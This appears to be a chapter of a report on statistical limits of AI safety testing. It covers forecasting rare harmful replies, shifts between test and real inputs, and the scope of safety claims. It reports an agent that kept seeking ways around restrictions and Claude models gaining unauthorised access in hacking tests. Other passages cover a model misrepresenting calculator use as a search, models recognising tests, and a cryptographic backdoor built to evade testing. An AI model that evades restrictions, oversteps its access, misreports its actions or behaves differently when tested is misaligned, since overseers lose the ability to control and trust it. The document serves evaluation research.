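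Repairs make such claims harder to support because, as with updates to a car's software, the earlier hours without a successful attack strictly apply only to the old version. The developer can replay all the old attacks in a few hours, but passing shows only that the new version resists those attacks. Red-teamers have to look for new attacks on the repaired version to learn whether the repair introduced a different weakness.

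## Forecasting rare model behaviour from a limited number of queries

A behaviour that never appears in testing can still occur many times in use, because a popular model receives far more queries than any test contains. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, give the example of a chat model likely to comply with a forbidden request on one prompt in a hundred million. A test of a million prompts has a 99% chance of missing all such prompts, but ten billion prompts in use would include about a hundred of them.

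By the rule of three, a million replies without a failure are consistent with as many as 30,000 failures among those ten billion. To estimate the risk more precisely without more queries, testers need more information from each query than whether the model passed or failed. Several researchers therefore measure how close the model came to failing on each query and extrapolate from those measurements.

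### Rare queries and rare replies

Most language models choose their words partly at random, so each query has its own probability of producing a harmful reply, called its elicitation probability. Two models with the same overall failure rate can differ greatly in how this probability is spread across queries. One might have a one-in-a-million chance of failing on any query, while another might always fail on one query in a million and never on the rest. A test that sends each query once is equally likely to find a failure in either model. But an attacker needs about a million tries to get a harmful reply from the first, while anyone who finds a bad query for the second can get one every time they use it.

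Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, showed how much you can miss by testing only a single reply. They asked five models 313 harmful questions without any jailbreak. They first had each model answer by always choosing its most likely next token, then randomly sampled 10,000 replies to each question.

| Model | Questions with a harmful reply, likeliest tokens only | Questions with at least one harmful reply in 10,000 |
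|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Some of these may be false alarms, which add up over repeated tries as they do in red-teaming. The judge can't have wrongly flagged much more than one in 50,000 of Olmo's replies, but it may have made more mistakes on the other models.

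### Extrapolating from the ten highest scores

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use m test queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among a much larger number of queries, n. They first measure the elicitation probability p of each test query. In most of their experiments, they choose one harmful sentence per topic and calculate the probability that the model would write exactly that sentence. The calculation takes a single pass through the model and works even if p is one in a billion.

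They then convert each probability into a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

The score rises with p and can take any real value, so every extrapolated score converts back into a valid probability.

Next, they take the ten highest scores and estimate how rare each one is. In a test of 1,000 queries, they treat the highest as a one-in-1,000 score, the second highest as a two-in-1,000 score, and so on. If S(ψ) is the share of queries that score above ψ, they fit the straight line

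ln S(ψ) = aψ + b,

where a is negative. To find the score that one query in n exceeds, they set S to 1/n and solve:

Q(n) = −(ln n + b) / a

The forecast probability is then exp(−exp(−Q(n))).

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima. Under fairly general conditions, the maximum of many independent draws follows one of three types of distribution, much as the sum of many draws follows a bell curve. If that type is the Gumbel distribution, the logarithm of S falls in a straight line at high scores. Jones and colleagues expect this type partly by analogy with the way language models improve predictably during training. This is a reason to try the line, but not proof that a given model's scores will follow it.

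Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, the highest elicitation probability is about 10^-4 and the tenth highest is about 10^-8, with the others on a line between them. The fitted line has a = −3.32 and b = −14.28.

| How rare the query is | Score | Elicitation probability | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | −2.91 | 0.00000001 | Measured |
| 1 in 1,000 | −2.22 | 0.0001 | Measured |
| 1 in 10,000 | −1.53 | 0.01 | Forecast |
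| 1 in 100,000 | −0.83 | 0.1 | Forecast |
| 1 in a million | −0.14 | 0.32 | Forecast |

Each tenfold increase in the number of queries halves the exponent of the worst query's failure probability, which rises from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁴, then 10⁻², then 10⁻¹. A tester who sent each of the 1,000 queries once would almost certainly have seen no failure, but the worst of 100,000 queries should cause a failure about one time in ten.

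Jones and colleagues forecast three quantities from such a line. The worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among n queries, here 0.1 for 100,000 queries. The behaviour frequency is the share of queries above a chosen threshold, so one query in 100,000 is above 0.1. The aggregate risk is the chance of at least one harmful reply if users send each query once:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

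In the example, this is about 40% for 100,000 queries. That is much higher than the worst query's 10% because many slightly less risky queries add to it.

### How accurate the forecasts were

For the main experiments, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries on each of 19 chemical and biological topics. They used 100 to 1,000 of these to forecast the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 others, for two Claude models and their base models. As a baseline, they fitted a normal distribution to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten, which amounts to assuming that −ln p is log-normal.

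| Quantity forecast | Average error of the line, in powers of ten | Average error of the log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Behaviour frequency | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Aggregate risk, from 1,000 queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An error of 1.7 means the forecast was wrong by a factor of about 50. The forecasts of worst-query risk were within a factor of ten 72% of the time, so the rest must have missed by more than a factor of 100 on average. The line was still much better than the baseline, especially for behaviour frequency, where the baseline's error rose from 3.3 to 4.0 as the test grew from 100 to 1,000 queries. The extra queries mostly make the estimate of typical behaviour more precise, which doesn't help if the curve has the wrong shape at the top.

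For safety, an underestimate is the more dangerous error. The line underestimated the worst-query risk 34% of the time, while the baseline did so 72% of the time. Schwarzer and Niekum explain that the line tends to overestimate because it treats the highest of 1,000 scores as a one-in-1,000 score. On average, on a logarithmic scale, the highest score is rarer than that, so the line climbs too fast.

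The probability of one exact sentence is only a proxy for the probability of harmful help, since a model can give the same instructions in many ways. Jones and colleagues therefore also sampled hundreds of replies per query from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a key ingredient or technique. Their forecasts of worst-query risk were wrong by a factor of only about 1.5, compared with a factor of three for assuming that the highest probability in the test would remain the highest. However, this task was easier because the larger sets had at most 10,000 queries, and a forecast of a probability high enough to show up in a few hundred replies cannot be wrong by many powers of ten.

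The method was also tested on ordinary use, with 100,000 sets of developer instructions for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine. The model answered multiple-choice questions in which one option was a behaviour such as resisting shutdown. Forecasts of behaviour frequency were off by an average of 1.05 powers of ten, compared with 4.10 for the baseline. A model's answers to invented questions may not predict what it would do when able to act.

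In all these experiments, the larger set was at most about 1,000 times the size of the test. Jones and colleagues think the method could extend to billions of queries with only slightly more extrapolation. This seems optimistic for a test of 1,000 queries, because an error in the slope affects the forecast more the further it extrapolates. For example, a safer model's worst test query might have a probability of 10^-36, and the fitted slope might imply that the exponent shrinks by 10% with each tenfold increase in queries. The forecast for the worst of a billion queries would then be about 10^-19. If the exponent really shrinks by 14%, the true probability is over 30,000 times higher. A slope fitted to ten random scores can easily be wrong by enough to cause this error.

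### Measuring one query with fewer samples

The forecast requires an elicitation probability for every test query, and measuring a small probability by plain sampling takes many replies. If a query produces a harmful reply once in 10,000 times, 500 replies have only about a 5% chance of containing one. Angell and colleagues reduce the number of replies needed by applying importance sampling to a model's replies instead of traffic situations.

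Researchers first compare the model's internal activity on harmful and harmless prompts. Partly removing the difference gives a version of the model that refuses less often. They can have this version write only the opening of a reply and let the original model finish it, which keeps the replies closer to what the original would write. They then weight each harmful reply by the probability that the original model would write it, divided by the probability that the altered process would. If 100 of 500 replies are harmful and their average weight is 0.0005, the original model's estimated rate of harmful replies is 100 × 0.0005 / 500, or one in 10,000.

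These estimates used 10 to 20 times fewer replies and matched those from 10,000 plain samples. The match is good evidence for probabilities down to about one in 1,000, but below that the plain samples are a poor reference. At a probability of one in 10,000, they contain no harmful reply 37% of the time, and Angell and colleagues left such queries out of the comparison. They also report a probability of 5 × 10^-12 for one question to Phi-4, which is too small to check by sampling. As with simulated crashes, the estimate will probably be too low if the original model can fail in a way that the altered version rarely does.

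The method made it practical to study small changes in wording. Angell and colleagues had the model Grok-3 rewrite 309 of the questions in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more likely to draw harmful replies. For one question about spreading xenophobia, Phi-4's probability of a harmful reply rose from about one in a million to 19% with the worst rewording. Plain sampling confirmed the general pattern. On a subset of 100 questions, Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful reply in 100 tries to 11% of the original questions and 61% of the worst rewordings. A low elicitation probability therefore applies to one exact wording and may be a poor guide to how the model responds when someone else asks the same thing.

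Angell and colleagues then split the 7,725 rewordings at random, and used 30% of them to predict the worst of the rest. If F(τ) is the share of test queries with a probability no higher than τ, the chance that at least one of n new queries exceeds τ is

1 − F(τ)^n.

The predictions were accurate, but the test was easy. The new set was little more than twice the size of the old one. Each question also had 25 rewordings, and it was very unlikely that all versions of any question fell in the new set, so nearly all the "unseen" queries were variants of questions already tested. Used this way, the formula also assigns no risk above the highest probability seen in the test, so it cannot replace extrapolating the tail.

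### Estimates that don't need an example

Jones and colleagues build on *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024), which studied a simpler problem. Its models always chose the most likely next token, so each input either produced a given token or didn't, and the only uncertainty was how many inputs did. Wu and Hilton used three small models with one to four layers, and tokens that appeared for between one input in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each estimation method could run the model 65,536 times, and Wu and Hilton ran it more than four billion times to find the correct probabilities.

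"Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models" compares two ways to estimate how often a model will produce a particular rare token. Importance sampling searches for inputs that produce the token, then adjusts the estimate because the search makes such inputs more common in the sample. The other method records the model's internal activity just before it chooses a token, splits each record into two parts and combines every first part with every second part. This turns 65,536 records into about 4.3 billion artificial ones, and the estimate is the share of these that would produce the token. The estimate is accurate only if the two parts vary independently.

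Importance sampling gave better estimates, but it depends on finding at least one input that produces the behaviour. Wu and Hilton point out that this can be impossible even when the probability is easy to estimate. If a model outputs a cryptographic hash of its input, nobody can find an input that produces a chosen output, but treating the outputs as random gives the probability of that output. Methods that use a model's internal activity might therefore be useful where red-teaming finds nothing. So far the evidence comes from single-token outputs and artificial inputs whose tokens are independent of one another, a much simpler setting than a conversation.

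Later work has improved these methods without removing their main limits. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, note that importance sampling often finds no example of the rarest tokens and returns an estimate of zero. Wu and Hilton had adjusted such estimates using the true probabilities, which a real tester wouldn't know. Parulekar and Liu instead break the rare event into a chain of more common ones. If one internal state in ten passes a first threshold, one in ten of those passes a second, and so on, nine steps reach a probability of one in a billion. When the scoring penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally, their method beat the recombination method on two of the three models and nearly tied on the third. When it penalised underestimates much more, the recombination method could win because it tends to overestimate.

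*SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar chain to estimate how often a model breaks its safety policy when a given fraction of its users are attackers. For fractions of one in 1,000 or more, the estimates differed from reference values by 2.6% on average. The reference values were themselves uncertain by about 28%, so the true error could be much larger. The tester also has to assume the fraction of attackers. If most violations come from attackers, doubling that fraction nearly doubles the estimate.

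### The same statistics in fuzzing

Extreme value theory has long been used in fields such as the timing of embedded computer systems. In *Risk Estimation in Differential Fuzzing via Extreme Value Theory*, Baez, Frias and colleagues (2025) applied it to a fuzzer that runs a program twice with different secrets, such as two stored passwords, and looks for the largest difference in the amount of work the program does. A large difference can let an attacker learn about the secret by timing the program. Baez and colleagues forecast the largest difference that further fuzzing would find.

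On nine larger Java programs, the average forecast was never too low, but it was 33% to 207% too high. For eight of the nine, the largest difference already seen would have been a closer guess. The forecasts are therefore more useful as cautious limits than as predictions, though the actual maximum can still exceed them. In a worked example with a password checker, the largest difference in the first 3,226 runs was 69 instructions. The central forecast for the next 20,000 runs was 73, but the actual maximum was 96, just inside the forecast range of 48 to 99.

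This is modest support for using the method on other systems. It also shows that the method needs graded measurements. Baez and colleagues write that it works less well as the measurements become coarser, and a simple pass or fail gives no size of failure to extrapolate. Language models are better suited in this respect, because an elicitation probability is a graded score even when every reply looks safe. Baez and colleagues also resample blocks of consecutive results to allow for the fuzzer's feedback, which they describe as a practical mitigation rather than a perfect fix.

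### When the line does not continue

The forecast assumes that scores beyond the test continue the line through the top ten. Schwarzer and Niekum note that bell curves and distributions with a fixed maximum, for example, do not have exactly straight tails. The forecast is too high if the scores rise more slowly than the line, and too low if they rise faster. A tester can check whether the ten points look straight, but the curve may still bend beyond them.

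A separate cluster of failures is harder to notice. Suppose that one query in 20,000 to the model in the first example uses a simple cipher, and that the model complies with such queries 90% of the time. A test of 1,000 queries has a 95% chance of containing none of them. In that case, the ten highest scores are the same as before, and so is the fitted line. Extrapolating from the line gives an estimate that the model complies more than half the time with only one query in 5.4 million, but the true figure is one in 20,000. Among a billion queries, the tester would expect about 185 such queries, and there would be about 50,000.

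A test of 10,000 queries would still miss the cluster 61% of the time, and the tester would need 60,000 queries for a 95% chance of including even one example from it. The scores would reveal the problem only if the test included such an example, whose score would be far above the line and should warn the tester not to trust the fit.

This kind of error also occurs with real prompts. Schwarzer and Niekum took user messages marked as toxic from WildChat, a public collection, and scored each by the probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. For all eleven models they tested, the forecast of the highest score was too low. In one case, chosen to illustrate a large error, the forecast from 250 prompts for 2,050 others was about 60 times too low. Most of the extrapolations Jones and colleagues tried were much longer.

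A better forecasting formula can't help if common queries carry little information about rare ones, so Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model instead. During training, they repeatedly forecast the highest scores in a large set of tasks from a small part of it, and adjust the model to make the forecast more accurate. In a game where a model must keep a password secret, this reduced the squared forecast error on new tasks by a factor of about 60 and lowered the worst-case risk. But the training can only correct errors that show up in the large set, so the model gets no direct training on cipher queries, for example, if nobody has collected any.

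The test queries must also come from the same distribution as the queries the system receives in use. Jones and colleagues suggest drawing them from past use or a small trial release. They also propose repeating the forecast after release, so that developers can track the highest elicitation probability as it rises and act before it becomes dangerous. Each forecast would then extrapolate less far, and repeated forecasts could account for gradual changes in what users ask.

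Forecasting is less help against an attacker who adapts. The attackers in these forecasts send queries from a fixed distribution, whatever the model replies. A real attacker who finds a query that works one time in ten can send it 22 times, for a 90% chance that it works at least once. They can also reword a query that nearly worked, or try ciphers because someone else reported success with them. A cluster of similar queries that accounts for one in 20,000 queries in ordinary traffic could then make up most of what that attacker sends.

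## When inputs in use differ from inputs in testing

A failure-rate bound from random tests applies only to the mix of inputs the testers sampled. Suppose a test fleet completes 300,000 drives without a crash, 300 of them in snow. By the rule of three, the crash rate is below one in 100,000 drives. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, considers an owner in a snowy region who meets snow on nearly every trip. For this owner, the 300 snowy drives show only that the crash rate is below one in 100. If the owner makes 200 snowy trips in a winter, an average of two crashes would still be consistent with the tests.

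In general, if no input is more than k times as common in use as in testing, the failure rate in use is at most k times the rate under the test profile. For the snow driver, k is 1,000. If an input occurs in use but could not have appeared in the tests, no value of k is large enough, and the bound does not limit how often that input causes a failure.

One input that was absent from testing can be enough to make software fail in use. Ladkin (2015), in *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software*, describes control software in which a particular combination of input values switches on a maintenance mode, and the software then mostly stops doing its critical job. Records from earlier customers usually won't contain that combination, but a new customer's equipment might produce it now and then. The software will fail each time, even if all its other inputs match the records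 perfectly.

The difference can also lie in something nobody thought of as an input. Ladkin describes a developer who had tried to avoid any dependence on GPS and assured the assessors there was none. The assessors switched on a GPS jammer, and the software soon stopped working as intended.

### Users, tools and settings

What people ask a chatbot can change within weeks. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that about 0.51% of US conversations on Claude.ai in one week were about elections or voting, and that about 0.01% asked whom or what to vote for. According to Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026), the share about elections or voting was above 5% on Election Day. A random test of 100,000 conversations from the earlier week would contain about 510 on elections, enough to bound their failure rate at 0.6% if none failed. It would contain only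 about ten requests for voting advice, too few to rule out a 25% failure rate even if all ten were answered well.

Test results also depend on which tools a model can use. Anthropic tested two models on more than 600 prompts about the midterms, and the models searched the web 92% and 95% of the time. Someone who builds a product on the same models without web search can't rely on those results, because the models would have to answer from training data that may predate the candidate lists.

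Testers often query a model through the developer interface that programmers use to build it into their products. After a chatbot election test in October 2026, Anthropic said that safeguards may have been inactive in the developer interface. Testers can check an explanation like this by putting the same questions to the consumer product. Proof News' *Leading AI Companies OpenAI and Anthropic Are Not Keeping Their Election Promises* describes such a check from 2024. On a handful of questions, the consumer versions of Meta AI and Google's Gemini gave stock answers that were not very informative but not inaccurate, unlike the answers from the developer interfaces. Anthropic had also said that its election safeguards would reach the Claude chatbot first. The interface can therefore affect the answers, but a developer who offers this explanation still has to show that it applies to the test in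 question. People also use products built on the developer interface, so a bad result there is a finding about those products.

### How far off an estimate can be

Srivastava calculates how wrong an estimate of the failure rate in use can be when a model behaves differently on certain inputs, which he calls triggers. Let ε be the share of triggers among test inputs, δ their share among inputs in use, and L the difference in failure probability between triggers and other inputs.

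Now compare a safe model with an unsafe one that behaves identically except on triggers. This is the earlier argument about one exceptional input, with probabilities added. All m random tests miss the triggers with probability (1 − ε)^m. When that happens, the two models produce the same results, so the tester has to give both the same estimate. Their true failure rates differ by δL, so the errors in the two estimates add up to at least δL. For at least one of the models, the expected error is therefore at least

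(δL/2)(1 − ε)^m.

Srivastava's own proof takes a less direct route and gives half as much, (δL/4)(1 − ε)^m.

Suppose the trigger appears in one in a million tests but in a tenth of uses, and the unsafe model always fails on it. A run of 100,000 tests has a 90% chance of missing it. Srivastava's formula then gives a worst-case expected error of at least 2.3 percentage points, and the direct argument gives at least 4.5. If the safe model never fails, the true failure rate is either 0% or 10%, so a tester who ran no tests and guessed 5% would be wrong by five points. The 100,000 tests therefore reduce the worst-case expected error by at most half a point.

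By the arithmetic behind the rule of three, a tester needs about three million tests for a 95% chance of encountering the trigger. If the unsafe model failed only half the time when the trigger appeared, the tester would need about six million tests for a 95% chance of seeing a failure.

### Testers who choose their queries

A tester who suspects that snow is a problem can drive in snow on purpose. Srivastava therefore also considers testers who choose each query based on the earlier replies. He scatters the triggers at random over the whole input space so that choosing queries this way doesn't help. Every new query has the same probability ε of being a trigger, so m queries find one with probability at most mε.

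The resulting bound on the error is much weaker:

(εL/4)(1 − mε)

With the same figures as before, the worst-case expected error is at least 0.00002 percentage points, which few people would worry about. The bound is so small because randomly scattered triggers are, on average, as rare in use as in testing. The gap can be large only if inputs in use hit the triggers far more often than a determined tester can.

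Srivastava creates this gap with a trapdoor one-way function, a cryptographic function that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse without a secret key. Each input to his model has two parts, and the model misbehaves only if applying the function to the second part gives the first. Whoever supplies the inputs in use has the key and can compute a matching second part for any first part, so every input in use triggers the misbehaviour. A tester without the key would have to guess, and with 128-bit parts a guess succeeds about once in 3 × 10^38 attempts.

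This result assumes that such functions exist, which is unproven. The tester must also be unable to compute the function forwards. Otherwise they could pick any second part, calculate the matching first part and trigger the failure at once. The construction fits a deliberately sabotaged model much better than it does a car in snow.

### Looking inside the model

Srivastava argues that inspecting a model's internals avoids these limits. His method uses a probe, a program that uses the model's internal activity to classify the current input as a trigger or not. The number of samples the method needs depends on the probe's quality, γ, and not on how rare triggers are in testing. This quality is the share of triggers the probe flags, plus the share of other inputs it correctly leaves unflagged, minus one.

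If both shares are 90%, γ is 0.8. Srivastava's formula then requires about 1.5 million samples from use, and as many from testing, to estimate the failure rate to within one percentage point at 95% confidence. In this theorem, the samples from use remove the limit, since anyone who has them and can judge the model's outputs on them could count the failures instead. By the same kind of inequality that Srivastava uses, about 18,000 samples would be enough for that, with no probe.

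The tester also has to know the probe's accuracy, which is hard to measure without examples of the trigger. Inspection would be more valuable if it could reveal a trigger that nobody had seen, as reading a program's code sometimes does. That may be possible, but the theorem doesn't prove it.

### How much real models resemble the worst case

Srivastava designed these models to defeat testing, and he acknowledges that the bounds do not imply that typical trained models have hidden triggers. The evidence so far is mixed on how much the bounds matter in practice.

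One possible trigger is whether an input looks like a test. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, asked OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to sort records of its own work into tests and real use. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of the records from each group of conventional tests as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations. A trigger that depends on an input looking like real use could therefore be rare in testing and common in use, without any cryptography. The model seems to have relied mostly on obvious signs such as exam-style questions.

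OpenAI writes that models' awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of some alignment tests, which check whether a model acts as its developer intends. However, a model that can recognise a test does not necessarily behave differently in one.

Other results suggest that ordinary misbehaviour changes much less between testing and use. Williams and colleagues had three models each answer 100,000 messages from WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. The rates of misbehaviour differed from those after release by a factor of 2.4 on average. In a related analysis, OpenAI found that 95% of such predictions of the rate after release were within a factor of about 11. By contrast, the trigger in the worked example above was 100,000 times as common in use as in testing. However, these comparisons cover known kinds of misbehaviour that are common enough to measure,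 and a hidden trigger of the kind Srivastava describes would be unknown and too rare to measure.

### What agents add

An agent may take hundreds of steps on one task. If every step independently had a 0.1% chance of an unacceptable action, at least one such action would occur in 2% of 20-step tests and 26% of 300-step tasks. Real steps aren't independent, because each result affects the next step, so testers can't reliably calculate the risk of a long task from short ones.

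Richard and colleagues reviewed 240 documented testing practices and identified eight assumptions behind them, all of which hold less well for agents. For example, testers usually assume they know which other systems the tested one will connect to, but an agent may choose its tools and information sources while it works, and may hand tasks to agents that joined after the tests. Each agent's output can be valid by itself and still conflict with another's.

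OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work alone for very long periods. When some of the company's staff used it, the model misbehaved in ways that the existing tests had not captured. Earlier models usually gave up when they met a technical restriction, but this one often kept looking for a way around it. In some cases every step looked acceptable but the sequence led to something that nobody would have approved, which a test that judges outputs one at a time would miss.

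OpenAI paused access and built new tests from the incidents. It also trained the model to remember its instructions on long tasks, and added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions and can stop the session. When OpenAI replayed a small set of earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low-severity. The replay is good evidence about the kinds of failure that had already happened, but weaker evidence about new ones.

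### Replaying real traffic

The most direct remedy is to take the test inputs from use. Williams and colleagues take conversations that people had with an earlier model, remove identifying details, cut each conversation off after a user message, and have the new model write the next reply. Another model then checks the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After release, the researchers apply the same checks to real conversations and compare the rates. They did this for several releases between August 2025 and March 2026, using about 1.3 million conversations.

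The method was good at predicting the direction of larger changes. Among 13 cases in which a type of forbidden content became at least 1.5 times more or less common, it was right in 12. OpenAI's existing tests, which use prompts that had caused trouble before, were right in seven. Its forecasts of the rates themselves were less impressive, as some of those for GPT-5.4 show:

| Incidents per 100,000 replies | Previous model, in use | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, in use |
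|---|---|---|---|
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 24.9 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.8 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |

Across all 20 categories, the forecasts were no better than assuming that rates would stay the same as the previous model's. In the 11 categories where rates changed a lot, the forecasts had a smaller error than that assumption in eight. The researchers had improved their method after GPT-5.4's release, but before they looked at the results.

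The least accurate forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had done a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. Most of this error came from differences between the test setup and the real product. With a perfect setup, the change in conversations between the two models would have put the forecast off by a factor of at most about 2.5 in any category. Old conversations therefore seem to be a good substitute for new ones in ordinary chat, but imitating the product accurately is harder.

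Rates also changed while the same model was in use, often by more than they changed from one model to the next. Updates to the model's instructions may explain part of this, but the changes suggest that testers should use their most recent conversations. The forecasts cover only part of OpenAI's traffic, since the researchers left out business accounts, the developer interface and conversations with attached files.

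Agents are harder to replay because their tools act on the outside world, so an unreleased model could do damage by repeating an old task on live systems. Williams and colleagues had another model imitate the tools, with access to the original records, a copy of the code and read-only versions of network services. A model asked to tell real sessions from simulated ones then mistook the simulated session for the real one 49.5% of the time, close to chance, compared with 11.6% without these aids. People or a stronger model might still notice differences.

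Simpler imitations of real use leave more untested. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes how the bank Nubank tests its customer-service agents on batches of 100 simulated conversations, each batch taking under ten minutes. These tests caught faulty tool calls and a wrongly configured server. But tools that change anything return made-up responses, so the tests can't show what the agent's actions would do to the bank's real systems. Even if all 100 conversations in a batch pass, the failure rate could still be as high as about 3%.

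Replayed traffic, like any random sample, will probably miss very rare failures. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling risky conversations, as in importance sampling, but add that even this would fail if the danger came from a new ability that old conversations never required.

### Restricting use, retesting and monitoring

A developer can also limit use to conditions more like those in the tests. A car that may not drive in snow doesn't need a bound for snow, provided that it detects the snow in time and can stop safely. Richard and colleagues likewise think that testers can support claims about an agent with a bounded mission, though not broad claims about everything it might do. Such limits make the product less useful, and people may ignore them.

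Resetting a system between tasks removes another difference between testing and use. Ladkin notes that some protection systems in nuclear power plants return to the same starting state after each use, so earlier events can't affect how they respond. A developer could similarly erase an agent's memory after every task. Tests would then no longer have to cover months of accumulated notes, but the agent would not remember its users.

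When the system changes, the developer has to test it again. This is easy to arrange for a new model version but harder when the owner of an outside tool updates it without notice. Richard and colleagues recommend deciding in advance when test evidence expires and who is responsible for the remaining uncertainty. A full retest takes as much work as the original test, so a developer who needs three million clean answers after every change will probably be tempted to call some changes minor to avoid retesting.

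Monitoring a system in service covers the inputs it actually meets, but it finds failures only after they have begun. A limited release reduces the harm. If the first owners complete 10,000 drives without a crash, the rule of three puts the crash rate below three in 10,000 for similar owners on the same kinds of roads and in the same kinds of weather. If the release starts in June, that bound won't cover driving in snow, because most of the owners won't meet any for months.

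## How test results support a safety claim

Test results can support one statement about a system's safety but not another that sounds similar. If red-teamers found no universal jailbreak in 1,736 hours, the developer can report that result. The developer cannot conclude from it that the model has no universal jailbreak, because that is a claim about every prompt anyone could write, and no amount of red-teaming can establish it.

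### Six kinds of claim

| Claim | Evidence it needs | A correctly worded example |
|---|---|---|
| A failure exists | One failing input that others can reproduce | "The original Pentium gives a wrong answer when it divides 4195835 by 3145727." |
| No failure occurred in these tests | A complete record of the tests, and an oracle that would have noticed a failure | "Waymo's cars had no crashes with serious injuries in 8.6 million miles in Atlanta." |
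| The failure rate is below a limit | Independent random tests of one fixed version, drawn from a stated profile | "At 95% confidence, this version answers fewer than one in a million of last month's queries unacceptably." |
| The system is safer than a named baseline | The same definition of failure and comparable conditions for both | "Over 271.3 million miles, Waymo's cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than the company estimates for human drivers in the same areas." |
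| A search found nothing | Who searched, with what tools and effort, and what would have counted as a find | "Red-teamers sent 198,000 queries to the production version and found no universal jailbreak." |
| No input causes a failure | A test of every input, or a proof | "This function returns the right result for all 256 possible bytes." |

Developers can easily claim more than their test results support. A developer whose chatbot passed 1,000 tests might write that it "does not give dangerous advice". Even if the tests were a fair sample of real use, the results are compatible with dangerous advice in three answers out of 1,000.

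The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) recommends that developers state which property matters, how heavily people will depend on it, and what conditions the claim assumes. For example, a railway signal might be allowed to show a wrong "stop" once in 10,000 hours, since this only delays trains, but a wrong "go" only once in 100 million hours. By the rule of three, supporting the "stop" claim takes 30,000 hours of testing without a failure. The "go" claim takes 300 million hours, or about 34,000 years on a single signal, so engineers need another kind of evidence for it.

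A search that finds no unsafe behaviour supports a safety claim only to the extent that it would have found such behaviour if it existed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems during hacking tests. The company first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and reported three incidents. A fourth later turned up in transcripts that the scan had missed. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged. This search found the four known incidents again and no others as severe.

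Finding all four again is some evidence that the search works. But a search that detects only half of such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time, so four cases can't show that it detects much more than half. Anthropic also knew what these incidents looked like when it designed the search, which makes them an easier test than an unfamiliar incident would be.

### Success proves more than failure

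In December 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute published results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no planted way in. EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra completed all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra completed 11 before an infrastructure problem stopped the twelfth, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every run.

One success would have been enough to prove that GPT-6.2 Astra can break into such a network without human help, just as one wrong division proved that the Pentium had a fault. The other 11 successes show that the first wasn't a fluke, and put the success rate for repeated attacks on this network above 78% at 95% confidence. But all 12 runs attacked the same network, so they give no comparable figure for networks in general.

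The proof also holds only under the test conditions. The AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) notes that the testers had disabled the models' cyber safeguards, so the results don't reflect how the models perform in public use. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was defending the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. A claim that the public version could break into a defended company needs further evidence.

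GPT-5.6 Sol's failures support a much weaker conclusion. If it also had 12 runs and failed them all, we could conclude with 95% confidence only that its success rate under these conditions was below 22%. An attacker who succeeds 20% of the time has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts.

With fewer runs, the limit on the success rate is weaker still. On an earlier and easier network, the AI Security Institute found that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, in three of ten attempts. Three older models had only five runs each at the largest budget. Five failures put the success rate below 45%, so by themselves they don't show that these models were worse than Mythos Preview. The number of completed steps is more informative, and it suggests a real difference in ability. Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, while the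 runner-up, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16.

A model may also fail because the tester stopped too soon. The AI Security Institute has shown that raising a test's limit on computing power changes the ability measured. Failure under a low limit is therefore weak evidence that the model would fail for an attacker with much more computing power. The model might also succeed with better tools or instructions, or it might be deliberately performing below its ability.

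This makes it hard to argue that a model is safe because it is unable to do harm. OpenAI was suitably cautious before it released Astra, writing that it "cannot rule out" that the model had reached the company's Critical level of hacking ability. It then scaled up its testing of safeguards to match that level. Under this approach, a developer has to act on a danger it cannot rule out, without waiting for proof that it exists.

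### Joining tests to other evidence

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Developers need one because their tests rarely cover everything they want to claim. The remaining evidence can come from analysis of the design, limits on use, safeguards that contain failures, monitoring and gradual release.

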